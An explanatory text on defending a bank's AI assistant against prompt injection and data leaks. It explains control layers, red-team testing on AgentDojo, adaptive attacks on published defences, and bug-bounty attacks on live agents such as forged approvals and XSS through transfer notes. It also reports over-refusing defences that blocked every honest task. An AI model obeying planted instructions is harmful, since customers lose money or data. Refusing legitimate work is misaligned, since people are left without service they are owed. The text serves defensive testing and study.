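Suppose the customer in the rent case has number 30517 in the bank's database and has saved the landlord as a payee. After the salary arrives, the customer logs in, asks why the standing order failed and then asks the assistant to pay the landlord 1,200 euros. The table shows what each party holds if the model ignores the stranger's note.

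| Step | Customer | Model | Bank's databases | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Login fixes the identity | A logged-in app | Nothing | A session linked to customer 30517 | Time of login |
| 2. Database returns permitted records | A question waiting for an answer | The bank's instructions and the question | Everyone's records, of which only 30517's leave | Which records the tool fetched |
| 3. Code replaces account numbers | No answer yet | Dates, amounts, notes and stand-ins | Stand-ins, real numbers and where each came from | The model's input, with stand-ins |
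| 4. Model drafts | No answer yet | A reply or a tool call for 1,200 euros to ACCT-7Q2M9X | No change | The draft, with stand-ins |
| 5. Code checks the draft | No answer yet | The same draft | The accounts this customer may see and pay | Result of each check |
| 6. Code restores real values | The finished reply | Stand-ins only | A stored payment with the landlord's real number | Payment number |
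| 7. App shows the payment | The amount, the landlord's name and NL91 ABNA 0417 1643 00 | Notice that a payment is waiting | The payment, marked as waiting | Time the app showed it |
| 8. Payment software pays | A confirmation | The result, "paid" | The payment, marked as paid | Outcome |

Steps 2 to 6 run once for the question and again for the payment. The customer's messages also go through step 3 before the model reads them, in case they contain an account number.

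Some designs leave the first step, authenticating the customer, to the model. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle emotional users, the agent follows a fictional bank's policy and authenticates each user by looking up the client number for their email address. If a real bank did this, anyone who knew customer 30517's email address could be authenticated as that customer, and the later steps would treat them as the account holder.

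The stranger's note enters at step 2 because it is part of the customer's own transaction history. The bank could leave notes out of this answer, but suppose it includes them. At step 3, code replaces the account number in the note with ACCT-K4T8WD, and the vault records that the number came from free text. If the note misleads the model, the model writes a tool call to pay 1,200 euros to ACCT-K4T8WD. At step 5, code looks up where the number came from and rejects the call, so the customer never sees an approval screen for that payment. The assistant can then ask which saved payee they meant.

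The check at step 5 can also compare the tool call with the customer's request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a customer who has moved house and asks an agent to update their address, change the rent payment and refund a friend. A language model turns the request into a short program with six tool calls. Separate software then compares each call the agent makes with that program and blocks a refund if the account or the amount differs. Such a check would also stop a rent payment of 12,000 euros to the landlord, which a check on the payee alone would allow.

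Just before paying, the software should also check whether the bank has since retried the standing order. If the retry succeeded, the landlord already has the rent.

### Why the order matters

Masking has to come before any outside model reads the text, including a guardrail model. In the architecture that Raghav and colleagues propose, threat detection runs before the software decides what to do with a request, and redaction runs afterwards. If the threat detector were an outside language model, it would receive the full account numbers. A bank can avoid this by running the detector on its own servers.

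The bank also has to decide what happens when a control breaks. Raghav and colleagues' design marks a request as failed if the software can't complete a required task, such as redaction. The customer would then get an error message instead of an answer, but that is a much smaller problem than letting the request continue after the masking software crashes, which could send unmasked records to the model.

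Code should replace stand-ins with real values only after the reply has passed its check. Suppose the assistant has retrieved another customer's account number from a badly written cache. If code restores the number first, it may reach a guardrail model, be written to a log and appear in the app before the check blocks the reply. If the draft still contains a stand-in, the checking software can query the vault about whether this customer may see the account and receive only a yes or no.

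The draft can still contain real numbers that the masking software missed, so the ownership test has to look for those too. The bank can repeat the test after restoring the values, in case the vault returned a wrong one. The repeat test exposes no new data as long as only the bank's own code reads the text and the app hasn't displayed it yet.

The approval screen, by contrast, needs the real values, because "Pay 1,200 euros to ACCT-K4T8WD?" doesn't show the customer who will receive the money. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built an approval system that draws the screen from the stored tool call and then carries out only that call. When they used language models in place of human approvers, the models refused some harmless requests, mostly because the screen showed a placeholder instead of the message text. People might do the same or, worse, they might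 get used to approving codes they can't read.

An attacker may also try to skip a step or change the payment between steps. To prevent this, the *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends that the server enforce the order of the steps and make a final check before executing the payment. The bank can store a state with each payment, such as drafted, checked, approved or paid, and let it move forward only one state at a time. If the customer changes the amount on the approval screen from 1,200 to 1,300 euros, the payment goes back to step 5 because the new amount has not been checked.

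OWASP also advises making it clear to customers whether they are logging in or approving a payment. If the app asks for a fingerprint for both, a fake login request like the one in Blue41's test could lead someone to approve a payment while believing they were logging in again. For payments, the app could require the customer to swipe across the amount before it asks for the fingerprint.

### Keeping account numbers out of the logs

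A bank needs logs to investigate attacks, but a log with full account numbers is a second copy for a thief to steal. It can also expose data inside the bank. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns that some software records whole requests and responses, which lets people with access to the logs see personal data they have no right to see.

David C advises organisations to consider recording the model's full input and output. The bank can do this and keep account numbers masked if it records the text after step 3 and before step 6. Investigators can then read the stranger's instructions word for word, with ACCT-K4T8WD in place of the account number. If they need the number, they can request it from the vault, which should record who requested it and why. No one should have unrestricted access to both the logs and the vault.

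Other software may have recorded the customer's message before it was masked. The web server receives the unmasked message, and a crash report can include whatever was in memory at the time. The bank has to check each separately. SEI's *FIO13-J. Do not log sensitive information outside a trust boundary*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University, says violations are common and gives the example of a program that logged its user's password.

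OWASP's verification standard excludes payment details from logs and allows session tokens only as hashes. A thief who found a usable session token in a log could act as the customer until the session ended. The bank can store the record of what the approval screen showed with the payment in its protected database, so the log needs only the payment number.

Chat records can be a large target. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* (Fowler), a security researcher describes finding three publicly accessible databases with about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, an American home repair business. The records included chat transcripts, audio recordings and transcriptions, with customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. A bank with a voice assistant would have to protect or delete its recordings too, because masking an account number in a transcript doesn't remove it from the audio.

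### The four controls against the four harms

The table assumes that each control works as designed and that the bank uses it alone.

| Control | Exposure to a supplier or in logs | Exposure to another customer | Unwanted payment | Changed account details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | Reduces: balances, dates and missed numbers remain | Untouched, unless the vault checks who may see each number | Untouched, unless the vault checks where the payee came from | Untouched |
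| Retrieval-time authorisation | Reduces: fewer records reach the model | Stops wrong fetches, but not leaks from caches or shared memory | Untouched: the stranger's note is in the customer's own records | Stops changes to other people's accounts, if it also covers writing |
| Output validation | Untouched: the model has already read the data | Reduces: facts without an identifier can get through | Reduces: it can reject a payee taken from a note | Reduces, if it checks tool calls |
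| Human approval | Untouched | Untouched | Reduces: the customer may approve a wrong payment | Reduces: the customer may approve a wrong change |

Of the three controls, only the access check at retrieval can completely prevent even part of a harm. None of them stops every unwanted payment, because a customer can be deceived into approving one.

Changes to account details need an extra rule, since a request to change a phone number has no payee or amount to check. OWASP recommends sending a code to the current phone number before replacing it, which stops a thief who controls only the chat.

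### When two controls miss the same thing

As with Anthropic's two injection checks, the benefit of combining controls depends on how often they miss the same thing:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two controls that each miss 1% of leaks together miss 0.01% if their misses are independent, and 1% if one fault defeats both.

Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one million replies would each leak data without controls, and each control misses 1%. The table shows how many leaks would get through.

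| Cause of the misses | Two controls | Three controls |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 100 | 1 |
| One-tenth from a fault that all the controls share, the rest independent | about 1,080 | about 1,000 |
| All from one shared fault | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the middle case, adding a third control would prevent about 80 more leaks, while removing the shared fault would prevent about 1,000. A bank should therefore look for shared faults before adding another control.

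A wrong customer identity can defeat three of the four controls at once. If a bug links the session of customer 30517 to customer 30518, the database returns 30518's records. The ownership test builds its list from the same wrong number and finds a match, and the vault restores the real account numbers. Human approval can still stop a payment if the server accepts only a code from a phone registered to the account's holder, but it doesn't prevent the leak, because displaying a balance doesn't require approval.

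Faults at large banks can show people the wrong account even without AI. The Register's *Lloyds app glitch exposed transactions to almost 500K users* reports that an overnight software change at Lloyds Banking Group in March 2026 let up to 447,000 customers briefly see other people's transactions. According to ThaiCERT's *Lloyds Banking Group Incident Exposes Transaction Data of Over 450,000 Customers* (2026), this happened only when customers opened their transaction histories within seconds of each other. Some of the exposed data contained National Insurance numbers.

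If an assistant fetched both its records and the list for the ownership test through a service with a similar fault, the test might compare another customer's transactions with that same customer's list and let them through. The test might still catch the error, since a fault that depends on timing may not affect both lookups. Fetching the list through separate software would make the test more likely to catch it.

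With a stolen or shared login, the session has the right customer number but the wrong person or program is using it. Approval may not help if an outside AI agent with the customer's login can also operate the banking app. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval counts as a second factor only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce it, and that it matters more whether the factors are independent than how many there are. Typing "yes" in the chat adds little protection, because software that controls the chat can type it too.

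Two controls can also fail together if they rely on the same list or code. If a thief changes the landlord's account number in the saved payees, the payment passes the check at step 5, and the approval screen shows the thief's account under the landlord's name. A name check with the recipient's bank can reveal the change because it doesn't rely on the saved list. If masking and the reply check use the same software to find account numbers, a number written in words can get past both.

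### Ryt AI, a published deployment

Few banks have described such an assistant in as much detail as Malaysia's Ryt Bank. Chua and colleagues, some of whom work for the bank or its AI developer, published an account of the bank's assistant, Ryt AI, in October 2025. Ryt AI has four agents, which all use ILMU, a language model built for the bank. Each agent has its own instructions and a small set of additional trained weights.

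A request to send 50 ringgit to a friend goes through these steps:

1. The guardrail agent checks whether the message is safe.
2. The intent agent classifies it as a payment. It would send a general question to the fourth agent, which answers from the bank's help pages.
3. The payment agent extracts the recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference. It asks the customer for anything missing.
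4. Ordinary software validates the fields and checks the balance, transfer limits and money-laundering rules.
5. The customer reviews a summary and approves, declines or edits the payment.

The agents share one underlying model, so a message that deceives the guardrail agent may also deceive the payment agent. The validation and the customer's decision don't depend on that model in the same way. Ryt AI handles only one transfer at a time, so customers don't have to check a long list for a wrong payee.

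Malaysian rules require two-factor authentication as well as the customer's confirmation for transfers between individuals above a daily threshold of RM250. For payments to shops, only the size of each payment counts. Ten shop payments of RM240 would therefore need ten confirmations but no second factor, even though they add up to RM2,400.

Of the four controls, the paper describes human approval most fully. For output validation, it describes software checks on payment fields but no check of replies for other customers' data. It doesn't describe tokenisation or a permission check on each record, although the intent agent recognises requests for balances and past transactions. The sample conversations contain full account numbers, which suggests that the model reads them unmasked. The bank runs the model on its own infrastructure, which is less risky than sending the numbers to a supplier.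 The bank may have controls that the paper leaves out.

At the time, Ryt AI had more than 50,000 users and processed about 80,000 transactions a month. The bank tolerated hallucinations, or made-up information, in at most 0.5% of high-stakes tasks such as transfers and 2% of lower-risk ones such as general questions. If the 0.5% limit applied to every transaction, up to 400 a month could contain an error. Most of these errors might never become wrong payments, because the validation or the customer could catch them. But if customers were the only check and caught nine in ten errors, 40 wrong payments a month would go through.

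Computer Weekly's *Ryt Bank taps agentic AI for conversational banking* reports that an outside company, Chemin, built a test set of tens of thousands of requests paired with the correct actions. The bank's chief product officer, Foong Chee Mun, said a score above 80% meant the model was "generally quite good". The 0.5% error tolerance is much stricter, but it applies only to made-up information, while the test probably covers all kinds of misunderstanding.

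RinggitPlus' *Ryt Bank Hits 1.2 Million Customers As Malaysians Turn To AI-Led Banking* reported in April 2026 that nearly half of the bank's 1.2 million customers used Ryt AI, more than ten times the number of users in the paper. An error rate that once affected a few hundred transactions a month could now affect thousands.

The assistant's memory lasts for only one session. Chua and colleagues say the system then discards the customer's messages, the model's output and the extracted payment details, which leaves less for a thief to steal. But they also cite production logs and describe an audit trail, so the bank must keep some records elsewhere, and they don't explain what these contain. In May 2026, Tencent Cloud (2026) announced that its chat service would carry Ryt Bank's AI commands and transaction information. Discarding the assistant's memory won't remove any copies that the chat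 service keeps.

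## How the assistant is tested by attacking it

Any of the bank's four controls can be in place and still have a fault, such as a database account with too many rights or an approval screen that shows the wrong payee. Testers look for these faults by attacking a copy of the assistant that holds invented customers and balances.

### What the attacker controls

A test result is hard to interpret unless the testers first write down what the attacker can see, change and repeat. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who writes text in at least one untrusted source, such as a transfer note, and knows the whole design, including the defences. The attacker can revise the text after each failure but can't change the model or the code that enforces the rules.

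A bank needs several kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Controls | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Transfer notes, and the text of an invoice that the customer uploads | The rent, or the customer's data |
| A logged-in customer | Every message in their own chat | Another customer's records |
| A thief with a stolen login | The chat, but not the customer's phone | A payment, or a new phone number on the account |

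Testers should keep their attacks within the limits of each channel, but they shouldn't rely on those limits to stop an attacker. The note on a standard euro transfer holds up to 140 characters and can't contain the angle brackets that web code needs. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how a security company got around both limits at its own bank by splitting encoded text across two one-cent transfers. The bank's assistant then decoded the text.

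### Two customers with planted records

To find leaks between customers, testers create two fictitious people who are easy to confuse. They have the same name, rent from the same landlord and receive nearly identical letters. Every record also contains a value that appears nowhere else, such as a balance of 1,140.37 euros for the first customer and 2,613.84 euros for the second.

A test run could go like this:

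1. Testers plant an attack in a transfer note on the first customer's account. On a copy of the account, they plant a harmless note of the same length.
2. A program logs in as both customers at once and asks why the rent payment failed. The fault at Lloyds appeared only when customers opened their histories within seconds of each other, so a test with one customer at a time would have missed it.
3. The program asks the assistant to pay the first customer's landlord.
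4. Code searches for the second customer's planted values in everything the first customer received, and in web requests, logs and the text sent to the model's supplier.
5. Code compares both accounts with their state before the run.

A search for exact values would miss a balance described as "about two and a half thousand", so people should also read a sample of the replies.

Testers then count the runs with a leak, the runs with a payment or change that nobody requested, and the legitimate tasks the assistant completed. They need the last number because an assistant could avoid every leak by refusing every request.

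### Each control on its own

A test can miss a broken control if an earlier control stops the attack first. For example, if the model ignores the stranger's note, the code that checks the payee never has to reject anything. *Bounded Agents* (2026) solves this by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. Its test software waits for the agent's first legitimate tool call and then adds the attacker's call itself, so the result depends mainly on the code that checks the call.

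The other controls need similar tests. Testers can plant account numbers and count how many reach the model's input after masking. They can also call the transaction tool with another customer's account and run drafts containing that customer's data through the reply check. To test the approval step, they can change the payee after the customer has approved the payment, or submit the same approval code twice.

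In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared four defences separately and in pairs, using a small agent that could transfer money, send email and delete files. The test had 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack, and 20 honest tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 0% | 0 of 20 |
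| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 20 of 20 |
| Code that requires a recorded confirmation | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Code that checks the details of the tool call | 6.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Warning and keyword filter | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Both code checks | 0% | 20 of 20 |

The warning and the confirmation check both stopped every attack. With the confirmation check, the model still proposed the harmful action in about half of the cases, but the code blocked it each time. The warning, by contrast, depended on the model's behavior to prevent harm.

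Yin then let an attacker rewrite each failed attack for up to seven rounds. The failure rate rose to 83.3% for the keyword filter and 30.0% for the check on details, but stayed at zero for the other two. None of these attacks defeated the warning, though Yin expects a stronger one to do so eventually. The attacker had no way to create a confirmation record, so the test didn't cover a customer who confirms a bad payment by mistake.

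After the separate tests, testers run the same attacks with every control on, and then with one control off at a time. If turning a control off makes no difference to the results, either another control stops the same attacks or the one turned off wasn't working.

### AgentDojo's banking suite

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark on which researchers tested FIDES and Progent, includes a simulated bank with 11 tools, 16 customer tasks and 9 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases.

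Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo*, a page of sample test items, lists requests to pay a bill from a file, update a rent payment and follow the instructions in a landlord's notice. One attacker's goal is to move $30,000 in transfers of at most $10,000 each, which would get past a limit on single payments.

A test case has four steps:

1. The software loads a fictional customer's account. Some of the text that outsiders could have written, such as the description of a transaction, contains a placeholder.
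2. The attack replaces the placeholder with instructions to carry out the attacker's goal.
3. The agent receives the customer's request and uses the tools, which change the simulated account.
4. Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the customer's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that deceives the agent might deceive the judge too.

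They report the attack success rate and two measures of usefulness:

- benign utility = tasks completed without an attack ÷ all tasks
- utility under attack = cases with the task completed and no harmful side effects ÷ all cases

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. No model completed more than 66% of the tasks across AgentDojo's four suites, even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too. One simple defence had the agent choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. This defence can't help when the customer's task, such as paying the rent, needs the same tools as the attack, which was true in 17% of the cases.

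The suite leaves out much of what a bank needs to test. It has no second customer whose data could leak, and in 2024 it didn't cover a customer who makes several requests in one conversation. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an injection could tell the agent to wait for a later request that comes with the tools the attack needs, as the stranger's note could in the rent case.

### Recent scores

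Recent papers report very different attack success rates on the banking suite. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested attacks designed to keep the agent from mentioning the harmful action in its final reply.

| Test | No defence | With a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Yin | 4.3% | 0.5% (both code checks) |
| Narisetty and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0% | 1.9% (Progent) |
| *Will the User Ever Know?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | – |
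| *Will the User Ever Know?*, Qwen3-235B | 88.9% | – |

The rates without a defence range from 4.3% to 88.9% because the papers used different models and attacks, so a bank can't compare two defences using scores from separate papers. Yin's two checks also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 6.9 percentage points, to 79.7%.

*Will the User Ever Know?* tested four models and found that the attack succeeded and stayed hidden from the user in 16.7% to 44.4% of banking cases, depending on the model. It stayed hidden less often than in the travel and messaging suites, because a payment often produces a confirmation that the agent mentions. A bank can inform customers more reliably by having ordinary code notify them of every payment, rather than relying on the agent.

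On AgentDojo as a whole, *Kairos* reports that its monitor reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of honest tasks with the monitor and 82.7% without it. With a stricter version that refused every action the written rules didn't clearly allow, the agent completed only 42.7% of these tasks and was no safer, within the normal variation between runs.

*FraudBench* (2026) tests how banking agents handle fraud attempts that adapt to their answers. In its preliminary results, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best security score, 64.5%, and gpt-oss-120b the worst, 49.5%. Gemini's score fell to 51.0% when it had to find the relevant bank policies itself. Each model had only one try per task, and another language model graded the results. The test also included no honest customers, so an agent that refused everyone could have scored well.

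### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attacks are public, so a defence can block them and still fail against a new one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

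The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. In the automated attacks, a program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next one. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the people together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

| Type of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
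|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Marking text by its source, or repeating the user's request | Above 95% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign, which had reported 2% | 96% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Hidden second run of the agent | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

These results weaken the case for relying on tags like those in PIBench. But the attackers had advantages that a stranger sending transfers wouldn't have. They had a lot of computing power, and in the tests of detectors their search program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

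In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a weaker attacker, who learns only whether an attack succeeded. They point out that someone who redirects payments to their own account can count the ones that arrive. AutoDojo gives a language model a ranked list of earlier attempts and has it suggest why they failed and write a new one. On an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. AutoDojo raised the rate against all of them except Progent. Against PIGuard, it rose from 0% to 28.0%, which is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured in a different setup but far too high for a bank.

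Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said than when the user named the action. Testers should therefore include requests such as "deal with this letter from my landlord" as well as "pay my landlord 1,200 euros".

Fixed tests are still useful because they run overnight at little cost and let a bank compare two versions of its assistant under the same conditions. Ma and colleagues object that the attacks by Nasr and colleagues are hard to reproduce because they often needed human help. A failed fixed test reveals a real fault in the assistant, but a pass shows only that it resists old attacks.

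### Adaptive attacks on Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues applied the same demand to defences outside the model. They argued that CaMeL, FIDES and Progent had earned their good scores mostly against fixed attacks, as had the 12 defences that later failed. Their summary overstates this by calling fixed tests the only evidence for these systems. They acknowledge in the paper that Progent's developers had also tried adaptive attacks, which succeeded about 0.5–4.2% of the time.

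The paper proposes that testers give the attacker full knowledge of the rules. The attacker should try to falsify the labels that show where data came from, deceive the person who approves actions and look for indirect ways to extract information. Testers should also count how often the system asks for approval.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran part of this test on Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their attack targeted the language model that drafts Progent's rules by presenting the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step. They repeated the whole test three times.

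| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, average of three suites | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Banking tasks completed under attack | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

The increase in banking is too small to mean much. With 72 cases in each of three runs, it corresponds to eight successful attacks instead of four.

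The test was also fairly weak. The milder wording meant to persuade the rule-drafting model may have made the agent less likely to obey. In the office suite, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the zeros there aren't evidence about Progent. Together with AutoDojo, the study gives some reason to think Progent is harder to defeat than a detector. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try an attack using only actions the rules already allow, such as paying a saved payee twice.

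### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan ran the public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives rates for individual models, including:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

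Agents that called tools, as a bank's assistant does, were the most vulnerable. Attacks on them succeeded in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 2.51% for coding agents. Many scenarios can have a weakness even when the success rate per attempt is low. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Dziemian (2026) adds in Gray Swan's summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that successes continued at a roughly constant rate until the end.

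The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. A bank that develops its test attacks on a cheap, weak model may therefore overestimate how safe a stronger model is.

All of these models now have successors. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

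### Attacks on live assistants

Security researchers also attack assistants that companies already use, and report what they find in return for a reward. Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a company that runs such reward programmes, earned more than $50,000 from customer-service assistants in a few weekends. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, describe several kinds of attack:

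- Some assistants accepted requests by email and identified the customer by the sender's address, which an attacker can forge. In other cases, two programs interpreted one address differently, so the attacker logged in as themselves and received the victim's data.
- One assistant limited guesses at a security code, but an attacker could get more guesses by writing the same email address in another way. Telephone systems sometimes had weaker checks for the same account.
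- An email imitated an earlier conversation in which staff had approved a refund, and the assistant accepted this as approval for $4,200.
- A message displayed harmless text to an employee while the assistant processed different text, so the employee could approve something they had never seen.
- An attacker's comment on a company's public forum entered the help pages that the assistant cited as a source.

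The article gives no success rate because it doesn't report how many assistants resisted. But most of these attacks relied on a weakness that AgentDojo leaves out, ordinary software that accepts a piece of text as proof of identity or approval. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction could still have fetched the wrong customer's data. A bank's tests therefore have to include its email, phone line and staff screens.

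Positive Security found a flaw at a real bank. The assistant repeated text from a payment reference or an uploaded PDF, and the bank's web page ran part of that text as code. The code could then act within the customer's session, and only two-factor authentication remained to stop it from emptying the account. A filter blocked one well-known form of the code but missed a less common one.

The PDF version needed only an ordinary request to add the payee from an invoice. For the transfers, the researchers also put some of the instructions in the customer's question, so they didn't fully show that the two notes alone would have been enough. The bank fixed the flaw two days after they reported it. A test that examined only the assistant's text, without opening it in the bank's web page, could have missed the problem.

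### What zero failures can prove

Arceo and Narsing's access check leaked nothing in 300 ordinary cross-tenant probes and nothing in 90 with injections. If each probe independently has a probability p of causing a leak, the probability of no leaks in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives a 5% chance of a clean result is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Probes, all without a leak | Highest leak rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
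|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses a limit of 16.8% for 20 trials, which matches a 2.5% chance of a clean result instead of 5%.

Even a 1% leak rate would be terrible for a bank. If 300 probes produce no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is 1.0%, and a single leak would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.001%, or ten leaks in a million replies, a bank would need about 300,000 probes without a leak.

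The calculation also assumes that the probes are independent. Suppose the 300 probes are 30 attacks with ten wordings each, and the wording never affects the result. The bank then has only 30 separate results, and the limit is 9.5%. More importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and an attacker looks for one that the testers didn't think of.

### Testing a rule's assumptions

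A rule in code can justify more confidence than any practical number of probes. Suppose code compares an account's owner with the customer number in the session. Its decision doesn't depend on how the customer words the question. The account may belong to the customer alone, to the customer and somebody else, or only to somebody else, or it may have no owner label. Testers can try all four cases, and a programmer can read the code to check that there are no others.

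This works only if the rule's assumptions are true, so testers should attack those:

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The session contains the right customer number | Log in many customers at once and reuse their database connections |
| Every record has the right owner | Compare all labels with the bank's list of account holders, then delete a label and check that access stops |
| Payments have no other route | Send a payment request through every older service that can reach the payment system |
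| Nobody can forge an approval | Claim approval in an email, a note and the chat, and reuse an old approval code |

Code can check every label in the database, whereas testers can only ever try a sample of possible prompts.

Yin cites a system that allows risky actions only when it finds a recorded confirmation. No attack succeeded while the records were genuine, but 8.8% succeeded when researchers forged 10% of the confirmations. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a fake refund approval that exploited the same assumption that confirmations are genuine.

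### Testing again after changes

A new model can resist old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was much better than its predecessor at resisting known attacks. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, but attacks the testers developed for the new version succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate test of five harmful tasks, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, so one attempt per case is too few.

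The bank should repeat its tests when it changes the model, the system prompt, a tool or the way the app displays replies. *Kairos* warns that if a defence is built into the agent's own software, its guarantees must be checked again after every update to the agent. Tests that directly supply the attacker's tool call depend much less on the model, so the bank mainly needs to repeat them when the tools or rules change.

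The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most banks to test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. Banks that supervisors select must also let testers imitate real attackers on live systems, normally at least every three years. An assistant that makes payments would probably fall under the yearly requirement. The act doesn't specifically require a test for prompt injection, and a yearly test is too infrequent if the bank changes its model every few months.

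Even a thorough test can't detect an attacker who waits until testing is over. For example, a company that supplies data to the assistant could behave normally until the bank approves the system. Singh simulated such an attacker on AgentDojo's banking tasks and estimated 1.98 additional security violations for every four tasks after approval. The remedy is to keep monitoring the assistant and withdraw its permissions when violations increase. In one of Singh's experiments, this reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, although the system also carried out fewer tasks.
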